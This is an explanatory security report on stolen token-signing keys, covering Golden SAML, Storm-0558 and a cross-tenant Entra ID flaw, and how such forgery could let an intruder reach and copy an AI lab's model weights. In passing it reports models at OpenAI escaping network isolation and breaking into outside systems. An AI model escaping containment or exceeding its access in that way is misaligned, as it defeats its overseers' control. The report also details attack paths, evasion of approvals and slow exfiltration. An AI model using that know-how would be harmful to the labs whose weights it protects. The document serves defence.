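CISA advises avoiding federation where possible, and Microsoft advises managing users in the cloud. Microsoft's incident responders also strongly recommend retiring AD FS where possible. Once AD FS is retired, Entra ID no longer needs to accept tokens signed on the organisation's own servers, and a stolen AD FS key is useless there.

CISA's guidance also mentions moving to an external identity provider. This removes AD FS, but if that provider signs tokens for Entra ID, the federation trust remains and another company holds the key. The organisation would need to ask that company how it stores and rotates the key.

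The full benefit comes only when the last relying service has left AD FS. If the organisation in the earlier example moves its 60 services at five a week, the work takes 12 weeks, and AD FS needs Tier 0 protection throughout. Administrators should move the most sensitive services first.

An intruder on the organisation's own network may still get into the cloud, as Storm-0501 did through a synchronised administrator account. Microsoft's responders therefore recommend that Entra ID administrator accounts exist only in the cloud. They also advise against giving these accounts mailboxes, so that nobody can send them phishing emails directly.

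| What the intruder does | AD FS as Tier 0 | AD FS with an HSM | Users managed in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the organisation's signing key | Harder, but possible with administrator rights on AD FS | Blocked | No key to copy once AD FS is off |
| Makes AD FS issue or sign a false token | Possible while the intruder controls the server | Possible while the intruder controls the server | Not possible once AD FS is off |
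| Adds a false trust in Entra ID | Possible | Possible | Possible, but easier to spot |
| Adds a credential to an application | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Changes a user's password in Active Directory | Possible | Possible | Possible if passwords synchronise to the cloud |
| Uses a stolen Microsoft key or a flaw in Microsoft's checks | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### The Microsoft key stolen by Storm-0558

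The scenario in the last row of the table happened in the 2023 theft of US government email mentioned earlier. Microsoft calls the Chinese group behind the theft Storm-0558. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

The attack needed two failures at Microsoft. The intruders got hold of a key meant for consumer accounts, and Microsoft's email service then accepted tokens signed with that key for business and government accounts. If the service had checked that the key was valid for those accounts, the intruders could not have used it to get into them.

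The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major incidents, published its findings in April 2024. It counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked.

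The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it in 2021. The company had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It corrected this the following March, saying it had not found a dump containing the key. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the intruders had obtained it.

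In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo says companies should fully invalidate and destroy signing keys after replacing them. Storm-0558 was able to use a seven-year-old key because Microsoft had neither invalidated nor destroyed it.

### A flaw that opened every tenant

In July 2025 the security researcher Mollema found a way into other organisations' tenants without a stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes "Actor tokens", undocumented tokens that Microsoft's services use to act on a user's behalf when they communicate with each other. An older interface for reading and changing Entra ID did not properly check which tenant these tokens came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could have acted as any user, including a Global Administrator, in almost any other organisation's tenant.

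The exceptions were probably the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. Mollema had no access to these, but thought the attack was unlikely to cross into them because they use their own signing keys.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. No customer setting could have prevented an attack, because conditional access policies didn't apply to Actor tokens. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. An intruder could have read the directory through the old interface without leaving a log. Changes were usually logged, but under a genuine administrator's name.

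Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft added further restrictions in August and found no sign of abuse in its own records. According to SecurityWeek, the company said the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve".

Even after the repair, a customer might want to know whether anyone had used the flaw. Mollema found that a change made with an Actor token appeared in the audit log under the administrator's account name but with the display name of a Microsoft service, such as Exchange. Customers can search for that mismatch. They have no equivalent way to check whether somebody only read their directory, so they have to rely on Microsoft's finding.

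An HSM at Microsoft could not have prevented this attack, because the Actor token carried a genuine signature.

### Whether the cloud adds a new risk

Both cases support the main objection to cloud-managed identity, that one mistake by the provider can expose many customers. But keeping AD FS would not have protected an organisation's Microsoft 365 data in either case, because Storm-0558 forged tokens that the email service accepted directly, and Mollema's method gave access to Entra ID without a sign-in through AD FS. A federated organisation that uses Microsoft 365 depends on the security of both its own servers and Microsoft's.

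Suppose such an organisation estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that an intruder will take over its AD FS, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a failure at Microsoft will expose its data. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 2.5 per cent a year. Without AD FS, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, plus the risk from any new mistakes the organisation makes in the cloud.

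If a service trusts AD FS directly and has no connection to Entra ID, moving it to Entra ID replaces the 2 per cent risk with the 0.5 per cent one. An organisation with few AD FS administrators, good logs and an HSM might still reasonably think its own servers are safer for such a service. Most organisations probably can't protect a signing key better than Microsoft now does, and those that mainly use AD FS for Microsoft 365 have little security reason to keep it.

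### Who was at fault for Golden SAML

If Microsoft considered federation with AD FS risky enough to advise customers to leave it, the company arguably should have warned them before 2020. ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris had urged the company for years to warn customers.

Harris said he identified the weakness in 2016, a year before Reiner published Golden SAML. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's security response centre did not treat it as a vulnerability, because an attacker would first need control of the customer's server. Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the feature that let one sign-in cover both their own network and the cloud. He told ProPublica that product managers refused, partly because they feared that admitting the problem would harm Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud business. He left the company in August 2020,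 a few months before the SolarWinds campaign became public.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said protecting customers was always the company's highest priority and that its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus".

The second part of that reply is well supported. CyberArk did not call the technique a vulnerability, and the NSA did not regard it as a design flaw in federation or SAML. Any system that accepts signed statements will accept false ones from someone who controls the signer.

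On the evidence ProPublica published, Microsoft had a defensible reason not to call Golden SAML a vulnerability but a much weaker one for not warning customers clearly. CyberArk thought the danger worth publicising whether or not it counted as a vulnerability. The NSA's statement is about design principles, and Microsoft could have made its products safer without changing those principles, as it later did with the domain check in Entra ID.

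An earlier warning would probably not have stopped the SolarWinds campaign, because the intruders forged tokens in only a minority of the cases Microsoft identified. It might have protected some of the agencies where they did forge tokens. No official inquiry has settled the matter. The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to review the SolarWinds intrusions as its first assignment, but it never did.

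### NIST's guidance on signing keys

NIST and CISA have since written guidance on both stolen keys and faulty checks in NIST Interagency Report 8587. The report has the same title as Galluzzo and Regenscheid's December 2025 draft, and NIST's *News & Updates* page lists the final version under 15 September 2026.

The US government classes its systems as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a breach could do. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* describes how the rules for these classes changed after the draft:

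| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in high-impact systems | Only in an HSM | In isolation, which may also mean a protected execution environment or a remote signing service |
| Key storage in moderate-impact and high-impact systems | Hardware-based | Hardware-based, hardware-backed or otherwise isolated |
| Longest recommended use of a signing key | 30 days if several cloud tenants share it, three months for a single tenant, one year on premises | 90 days for high-impact systems, and preferably under a year for others |

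The new limits are stricter for some organisations and looser for others. Under the draft, an agency with a high-impact system on its own premises could have used a key for a year, but the limit is now 90 days. A cloud provider whose high-impact customers share a key also gets 90 days, up from the 30 recommended in the draft, even though the theft of a shared key would expose the most customers.

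The AD FS default of one year is too long under the final version. With a 90-day limit, administrators would replace the key about four times a year. In the earlier example, each replacement took ten hours of manual updates at 15 services, so the yearly total would be about 40 hours. Frequent replacement also gives staff practice for an emergency.

Shorter key lifetimes limit how long an intruder can use a stolen key, but they don't help if the intruder can return for the new one or if a service accepts a key it should never have trusted. The final version therefore recommends that services verify the signing key, issuer, intended audience and validity period before granting access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft also required providers to limit each key to the smallest reasonable group of customers. Storm-0558 could not have forged government tokens with a consumer key if Microsoft had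 enforced such a limit.

Following the guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that providers are responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers configure their services and review permissions. The two have to work together when somebody steals a key. Before moving its users to a cloud provider, an organisation should ask:

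- where the provider keeps its signing keys, and how it isolates the software that uses them
- how old its oldest active key is, and whether it replaces keys automatically
- which other customers' tokens the same key can sign
- which sign-ins and directory reads appear in the customer's logs
- how quickly it will tell customers about a stolen key

### Microsoft's changes to its own keys

Microsoft has reported progress on several of these points through its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it started in November 2023. In September 2024 it said it now generated, stored and automatically replaced the signing keys for Entra ID and consumer accounts in an HSM service. In April 2025 it reported moving the software that signs consumer tokens onto confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory and isolate it from the host computer. By November 2025 it had done the same for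 95 per cent of the machines that sign for Entra ID.

The HSM stops an intruder from copying the key, but not from taking over the software that requests signatures. The confidential machines in the second step make that takeover harder.

Microsoft is also moving its services to a standard library for checking tokens, to prevent mistakes like the one that let Storm-0558 use a consumer key. In April 2025 it said the library checked 90 per cent of the Entra ID tokens presented to its own applications. Three months later, Mollema found the Actor token flaw in an interface that Microsoft was already retiring. The 90 per cent figure is therefore only partly reassuring, because the services not yet using the library may be the oldest and least carefully maintained.

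### Tokens bound to a device

Better key storage doesn't protect a token after the identity provider has issued it. Microsoft's responders describe an administrator who used separate accounts for everyday and administrative work but signed in to both on the same computer. Malware from a phishing email stole the tokens for both accounts, and the attacker eventually took over the tenant.

Binding a bearer token to a device makes a stolen copy much less useful:

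1. The user's device creates a key pair and keeps the private key in a protected chip.
2. The service records the public key when it opens the session.
3. The service regularly asks the device to prove that it still has the private key.
4. If somebody copies the session to another computer, that computer can't give the proof and the session ends.

Microsoft's token protection for Entra ID binds a device's main refresh token to that device. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a similar protection for web browsers, called device-bound session credentials, as an emerging technology.

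Binding would have limited the theft from the administrator's computer, but it leaves several other attacks open:

| Attack | Why binding does not stop it |
|---|---|
| Golden SAML | The forger starts a new session, and the service binds it to the forger's own device |
| Malware that stays on the user's device | It can use the session there without copying anything |
| A phishing site that relays the sign-in | The attacker's computer completes the sign-in, so the service may bind the session to that computer |
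| A secret added to an application | The secret works from any computer unless the organisation restricts it |
| A flaw in the provider's checks | The intruder may avoid the check that enforces the binding |

Physical security keys block relayed sign-ins because they don't work on a site with the wrong address. Allowing only registered devices can stop a forger, as long as a forged sign-in isn't enough to register a new device.

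The NIST draft also includes two options that work against Golden SAML itself. One is for a relying service to require its own second factor, such as a security key the user has registered directly with it. An intruder who forges a token can claim that the user passed MFA at the identity provider, but won't have the security key. According to the draft, requiring a second factor this way is inconvenient for users, and organisations are expected to reserve it for a few high-risk systems.

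A relying service can also collect the token directly from the identity provider, so that the browser carries only a temporary reference, which the service exchanges for the token. A token forged elsewhere with a stolen signing key then fails because the identity provider has no record of it, even if the organisation has not yet discovered the theft. This works only if the service refuses tokens that arrive through the browser, and it offers no protection from an intruder who controls the identity provider.

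## What this means for AI labs whose single sign-on guards their clusters

Researchers at an AI lab may reach its clusters, large groups of computers with AI chips, through the same single sign-on system that opens their email. On those clusters they work with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that somebody who stole the weights could run the model on outside computers, beyond the lab's monitoring and safeguards. One option in NIST's draft, a separate second factor for a few high-risk systems, would suit the storage where a lab keeps its weights.

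No well-known public case involves an intruder using forged tokens against an AI lab. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, lists the SolarWinds intrusion, Storm-0558's forged tokens and a 2022 breach of the identity provider Okta as examples of attacks through suppliers. Applying their lessons to labs is an inference from how the systems work.

### What labs have published about access to weights

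OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research clusters in unusual detail. They ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Entra ID as the foundation of their identity system. Kubernetes, which distributes jobs across many computers, limited what each researcher could do according to their role. Researchers needed approval from more than one person to reach storage that held model weights, and the permission expired after a set time. The storage also required authentication through Azure, and the research network could send data only to approved internet addresses.

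OpenAI described this as a snapshot that would change, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 still lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, MFA and detailed logs.

Anthropic similarly requires an employee who needs access to weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, a control it calls experimental. It mentions single sign-on only briefly, among more ordinary access controls.

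Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically, as the SVR did with the victims it pursued. According to a summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's later policy, the company may be unable to meet its higher security levels alone. The summary cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

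Neither company explains in its account which system verifies the people who approve access. OpenAI also doesn't say whether Entra ID checks its employees' sign-ins itself or accepts tokens from another identity provider. Forging SAML tokens with a key stolen from AD FS, the attack known as Golden SAML, may therefore not work against either lab. But Storm-0501 added a false federation trust to a tenant that did not need AD FS, and an intruder with enough rights in a lab's tenant could try to do the same.

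RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1, the lowest of its five security levels, because it gives attackers fewer sign-in methods to attack. At SL2, RAND also asks for a hardware security key whenever somebody works with model weights, or with code or settings that protect them, unless they used the key within the last minute or so. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's staff already use such keys. Hardware keys make it much harder to take over one employee's account, but they don't stop an attacker who forges tokens with a stolen signing key unless the weight storage itself checks the hardware key.

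### One researcher's route to the weights

Consider a hypothetical lab with 1,500 employees, a cluster of 20,000 AI chips and a new model whose weights fill one terabyte. Its identity provider runs on the lab's own servers and signs tokens for every other system. A researcher who needs the new model goes through these steps:

1. The researcher signs in to the identity provider with a password and a security key, and receives a SAML token.
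2. A certificate service accepts the token and issues an SSH certificate, valid for 12 hours. SSH is the standard way to work on a remote computer, and the certificate admits the researcher to the cluster.
3. Kubernetes accepts the same sign-in and lets the researcher start jobs for their project.
4. The cloud provider exchanges the sign-in for a role, a temporary set of permissions to use particular storage and services.
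5. The code repository accepts the sign-in too, and the researcher downloads the program that will use the model.
6. The researcher asks for the weights. A colleague signs in to the approval service and agrees, and the weight store releases the files.

Some of these systems expect tokens in a newer format, OpenID Connect, so the lab runs a gateway that accepts a SAML token and issues an OpenID Connect token. The gateway doesn't protect against forgery. If it accepts a forged SAML token, it issues a genuine OpenID Connect token.

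Short-lived certificates are a good defence against ordinary theft, because a certificate copied from a laptop is useless the next day. They do little against an intruder who can sign in as any employee, because that intruder can get a new certificate every morning.

### What one stolen signing key opens

Suppose an intruder copies the lab's token-signing key. If the lab's VPN also relies on the identity provider, a forged token gets the intruder onto the internal network as well. Unless the lab admits only registered devices, the intruder can then choose a suitable employee to impersonate at each system:

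| System | Employee to impersonate | What it opens | What may remain after the lab replaces the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH certificate service | A cluster administrator | The computers in the cluster | Unexpired certificates and open connections |
| Kubernetes | A cluster administrator | All jobs, and the secrets they use | Running jobs and their credentials |
| Cloud roles | A cloud administrator | Storage, network settings and logs | Temporary credentials, usually for hours, and any new accounts |
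| Code repository | An engineer | Source code and the system that builds software | Personal access tokens and altered code |
| Weight store | A researcher and an approver | The weights | The approval, until it expires, and every copy |

An intruder may not need to impersonate an administrator to learn a lot. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. At a lab organised this way, an intruder could see such details with a forged token in almost any engineer's name.

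Internal AI tools could also speed up an intruder's search. According to a court filing described by NDTV, an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' travel. That case involves an alleged insider with a real account, but a forger signed in as an employee could ask such a tool the same questions.

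### Two approvers and one identity provider

Anthropic says, correctly, that its two-party rule makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. But a stolen signing key compromises every account at once. In the hypothetical lab, the intruder signs in as the researcher to request the weights, then as the colleague to approve the request. The approval service records two people, each with a valid token.

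Suppose that each year an intruder has a 3 per cent chance of taking over any given employee's account, independently of other accounts, and a 1 per cent chance of taking over the identity provider.

- If one person can release the weights, the chance of a compromise is about 4 per cent.
- If the lab requires two people, it falls to about 1.1 per cent.
- If the lab requires three people, it is still about 1 per cent.

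The second approver is worthwhile, but a third adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the identity provider.

Requiring approvers to use hardware keys doesn't change this if the identity provider checks those keys, because the intruder can also forge the claim that a key was used, as in the day 11 example.

Approval rules for code can fail in the same way. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve changes to the code that configures its research infrastructure. If the code repository identifies those people only by single sign-on, a forger can write a change as one person and approve it as others. Anthropic requires developers to sign their changes cryptographically, which is stronger as long as a forged sign-in isn't enough to register a new signing key.

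### Access that survives in jobs and agents

A training job may run for weeks, much longer than any employee's session, so it has its own credentials. Kubernetes issues and renews these without contacting the identity provider. If an intruder starts a job that looks like a routine test and the lab later replaces its SAML signing key, the job keeps running and can keep reading new versions of the model as the cluster saves them. The credentials that the SolarWinds intruders added to existing applications likewise did not depend on the signing key.

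AI agents create the same problem in more places. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November 2026 report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says OpenAI's employees can let internally deployed models use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An agent that works overnight needs credentials that stay valid while the employee is away. Ending the employee's single sign-on session may leave all of those credentials working.

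To evict an intruder, a lab therefore needs a list of running jobs and agents, with the person responsible for each. Staff should ask each person over the secure channel whether they started the ones listed under their name, stop any that nobody recognises, and restart the rest with new credentials and reviewed code.

The lab's SSH certificate service also has a signing key, and Kubernetes has another for the credentials it gives to jobs. An intruder who became an administrator of either system may have copied its key and could use it to make new credentials even after the lab replaced the identity provider's key. The lab should replace these keys too.

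At an assumed €2 per chip per hour, stopping a 20,000-chip cluster costs €960,000 a day, or €3.84 million for a four-day eviction like the one in the earlier sample schedule. Managers will want to keep the training run going, which is another reason to know beforehand which jobs are safe to leave alone.

OpenAI's Control Room, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), could be a template for this. It gives every research job that uses a model a unique identifier. Each time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is unavailable, the software doesn't let the job continue. OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to.

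OpenAI built Control Room to stop misbehaving models, but a lab could use the same design to cut off an intruder's jobs. The check runs where the model produces its output, so it works even if the intruder wrote the job's code. To stop a job from copying weight files, a lab would need a similar check at the weight store.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Once the intruder can read the weights, the remaining obstacle is getting them out. Copying a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about nine days at ten megabits per second.

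| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 11 per cent |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.1 per cent |

A limit on how fast data can leave the network still works when an intruder can impersonate legitimate users, because it applies to everyone. An intruder with a forged token can get into the weight store as an authorised researcher, but can't send data out any faster than a real researcher could. Anthropic expects its limits eventually to be low enough that an intruder who had compromised much of its other infrastructure would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

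The limit has to apply to all outbound traffic together. If each user can send ten megabits per second, an intruder who impersonates 50 users can send 500 and copy out the terabyte in about four and a half hours. An ordinary single sign-on should not be enough to raise the limit, because the intruder could impersonate the network administrator.

Network isolation also has to cover every way out. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

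A patient intruder may be able to copy the model slowly, since the SolarWinds intruders had access to some networks for months. An intruder who used only a tenth of a ten-megabit-per-second limit to avoid attention would finish in 93 days. Storing each number in the model with a quarter as many bits would cut this to about 23 days, or 2.3 days at the full limit, but would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

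A bandwidth limit only slows the intruder, so the lab also needs alarms that can catch the transfer before it finishes. Even at one megabit per second, the intruder sends about 76 gigabytes a week. An alarm on the weekly total sent to each destination could catch a transfer too slow to stand out at any one moment, though a careful intruder might then spread it over several destinations.

Outbound limits do much less to protect a lab's research secrets. A later RAND report, which extends the framework to algorithmic insights, points out that these insights are spread through code, documents and conversations and can leak through channels with very little capacity. A five-gigabyte code repository takes just over an hour to copy at ten megabits per second, so for code the lab has to rely on limiting what each employee can see.

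### What a rebuild can still protect

A lab can make a stolen signing key useless by replacing it, but it cannot recall stolen weights, because the copy runs on the thief's computers without contacting the lab. Encrypting the lab's own weights afterwards does not affect the stolen copy.

The lab may at least be able to tell from its network records whether the theft was possible. If the intruder had access for five days and the lab limited total outbound traffic to ten megabits per second throughout, at most 540 gigabytes could have left over the network. That rules out an uncompressed copy of the whole terabyte, but not a compressed one. A lab without a limit or reliable records would have to assume that the intruder took everything they could read.

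The rebuild mainly protects the next model. Suppose the intruder copies the current model on day 5, the lab finds the intrusion on day 60 and completes the eviction on day 70, and the next model finishes training on day 200. The intruder has the current model and perhaps early versions of the next one, but the finished version is safe from this intruder if the eviction worked. Because AI is improving so quickly, that version may soon be worth much more than the stolen one.

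The lab should also check whether an intruder with write access to the cluster altered training data, code or model checkpoints. If the lab stored cryptographic hashes of these files on a separate system when it created the files, it can identify the changed ones and restart training from the last checkpoint it trusts.

### A separate identity system for cluster administrators

The lab could give its cluster administrators accounts in a second identity system that doesn't trust the corporate one. A token forged with the corporate key would then give no administrative access to the cluster. This works only if the two systems don't synchronise accounts and administrators can't recover lost passwords through corporate email.

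The second system may be weaker than the first, because fewer staff maintain it and fewer users are there to notice faults. RAND advises organisations at its two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2, to use existing authentication products unmodified, since anything they build is more likely to add vulnerabilities than fix them. From SL3 upwards, it considers custom work on top of established products justified.

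Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over the main identity system and a 2 per cent chance of taking over the second, and that these chances are independent. The risk to the cluster depends on how the lab connects them:

| The cluster accepts | Chance of compromise each year |
|---|---|
| Only the main system | 1 per cent |
| Either system | About 3 per cent |
| Only the second system | 2 per cent |
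| Both systems together | 0.02 per cent |

Adding a weaker system as an alternative to the main one increases the risk, and so does replacing the main one with it. Requiring both is far safer, although the real risk would be higher than 0.02 per cent because the same people and laptops may connect the two systems.

The arrangement is manageable for a small group, such as thirty administrators who each carry a second security key and use a dedicated workstation. Giving 1,500 employees a second account would create many more forgotten accounts and much more helpdesk work. Researchers can keep using single sign-on to start ordinary jobs, as long as those jobs can't read the most sensitive weights without further approval.

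### Approvals that the weight store checks itself

For access to the weights, the lab can take the identity provider out of the decision altogether. The weight store keeps its own list of the public keys belonging to employees' hardware security keys, and handles a request like this:

1. The researcher asks for a particular set of weights, with a reason and a time limit.
2. The weight store sends a challenge tied to that request to the researcher and to an approver.
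3. Each of them touches their security key, which signs the challenge.
4. The weight store checks both signatures against its list and confirms that they came from two different people.
5. It allows the files to be decrypted until the time limit expires.

An intruder with the token-signing key can forge single sign-on logins for both people but can't produce either person's hardware signature. Requiring these signatures is the best of the four remedies against a stolen signing key, and it doesn't change how employees sign in elsewhere.

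Signing requests with security keys has its own weak points. If an employee can replace a lost key after an ordinary single sign-on, the intruder can register one too, so employees should register keys in person. A cloud administrator must not be able to read the storage or its decryption key directly. Most security keys have no screen, so malware on a laptop could show the employee one request while the key signs another. The approver should review the request on a separate, well-protected computer.

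The approvers' workload depends on what needs approval. Forty requests a day at five minutes each take a little over three hours, which a team can share. If the lab also required approval for each of 2,000 daily jobs, those approvals would take about 167 hours a day and occupy 21 people full-time, who would soon approve requests without reading them.

Most jobs should therefore use the model through a service that returns its output but gives no access to the weight files. OpenAI's framework limits and monitors this kind of access too. For the few jobs that need the files, two people could approve a version of the code, and the weight store could release the files only to that version. This is hard because the store needs reliable proof of which code a job is running, and research code changes constantly. According to Raj, OpenAI put its own check in the model-running software partly for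 that reason.

### Isolated training networks

OpenAI has recently gone beyond access rules and cut its training clusters off from the internet, mainly to contain its own models. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network and cloud barriers around the whole cluster and the continual attempts by the company's strongest models to get past them.

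These barriers should also hinder a human intruder, but the sign-on system can be a gap in them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its testing agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the software and tightened the network restrictions.

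If an isolated cluster accepts corporate single sign-on through a gateway, an intruder with the signing key can still pose as a researcher and get in. For full protection, the cluster needs its own identity provider inside the isolated network, which the lab then has to maintain to a high standard.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, proposes isolating the cluster. SL5 is meant to resist top-priority operations by the world's most capable intelligence services. Under *Security Architecture*, the part on networks, the cluster has no external connections, and weights stay in enclaves inside it that run only a minimum of approved software. A physical limit on each enclave's connection is supposed to prevent the theft of weights even if other protections fail. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted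 physical media.

This addresses a failure of the identity system more completely than anything the labs have described, because a forged token cannot change a physical limit. But it is a long way off for most labs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as updated in June 2026, has 43 controls and a target date of 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because labs have to plan these years ahead.

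Even isolated networks develop unintended connections. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks had about 300 of these a year. Many such networks run automatic tests for connections to the internet, and a lab would need to do the same.

Isolation also disrupts research more than any other remedy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stronger security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs remained paused until engineers could move them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built so that agents could practise browsing without the live internet. OpenAI's decision to accept the delays is some evidence that AI leaders can give up speed for security, at least after a serious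 incident, although Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV, wrote that competing AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Isolation protects only the weights that stay in the isolated network. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that weights are useful to the public mainly when they are online, so a lab has to copy a finished model to the servers that handle customer requests. Those servers need the same approval checks and outbound limits, because an intruder could otherwise wait for the release and steal the weights from them.

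### Rehearsed rebuilds

A lab can prepare so that rebuilding its identity system takes much less work. In its 2024 account, OpenAI describes keeping the expected settings of its research infrastructure as code and enforcing them automatically, usually several times a day. With such a system, staff can recreate a cluster's configuration much faster than by hand.

If an intruder altered the code that configures a cluster, rebuilding the cluster from that code will apply the altered version to every new computer. The lab should keep a signed copy of the approved configuration offline, compare it with the live version before a rebuild, and update it only after a review that doesn't depend on single sign-on.

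In a useful rehearsal, the team assumes that nobody can trust the identity provider. It builds a replacement, creates new signing keys for SSH and Kubernetes, and restores access for a few researchers. The team then stops a sample job, restarts it from saved work with new credentials, and checks that the old credentials fail. Using 200 chips for 12 hours would cost about €4,800 at the price assumed earlier, compared with €480,000 for the whole cluster.

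The small test will miss some problems that appear only at full size, such as thousands of jobs requesting new credentials at once. But it should reveal forgotten connections and missing instructions while the lab has time to fix them. If it shortened a real four-day stoppage by one day, it would save €960,000, enough to cover the chip costs of 200 rehearsals.
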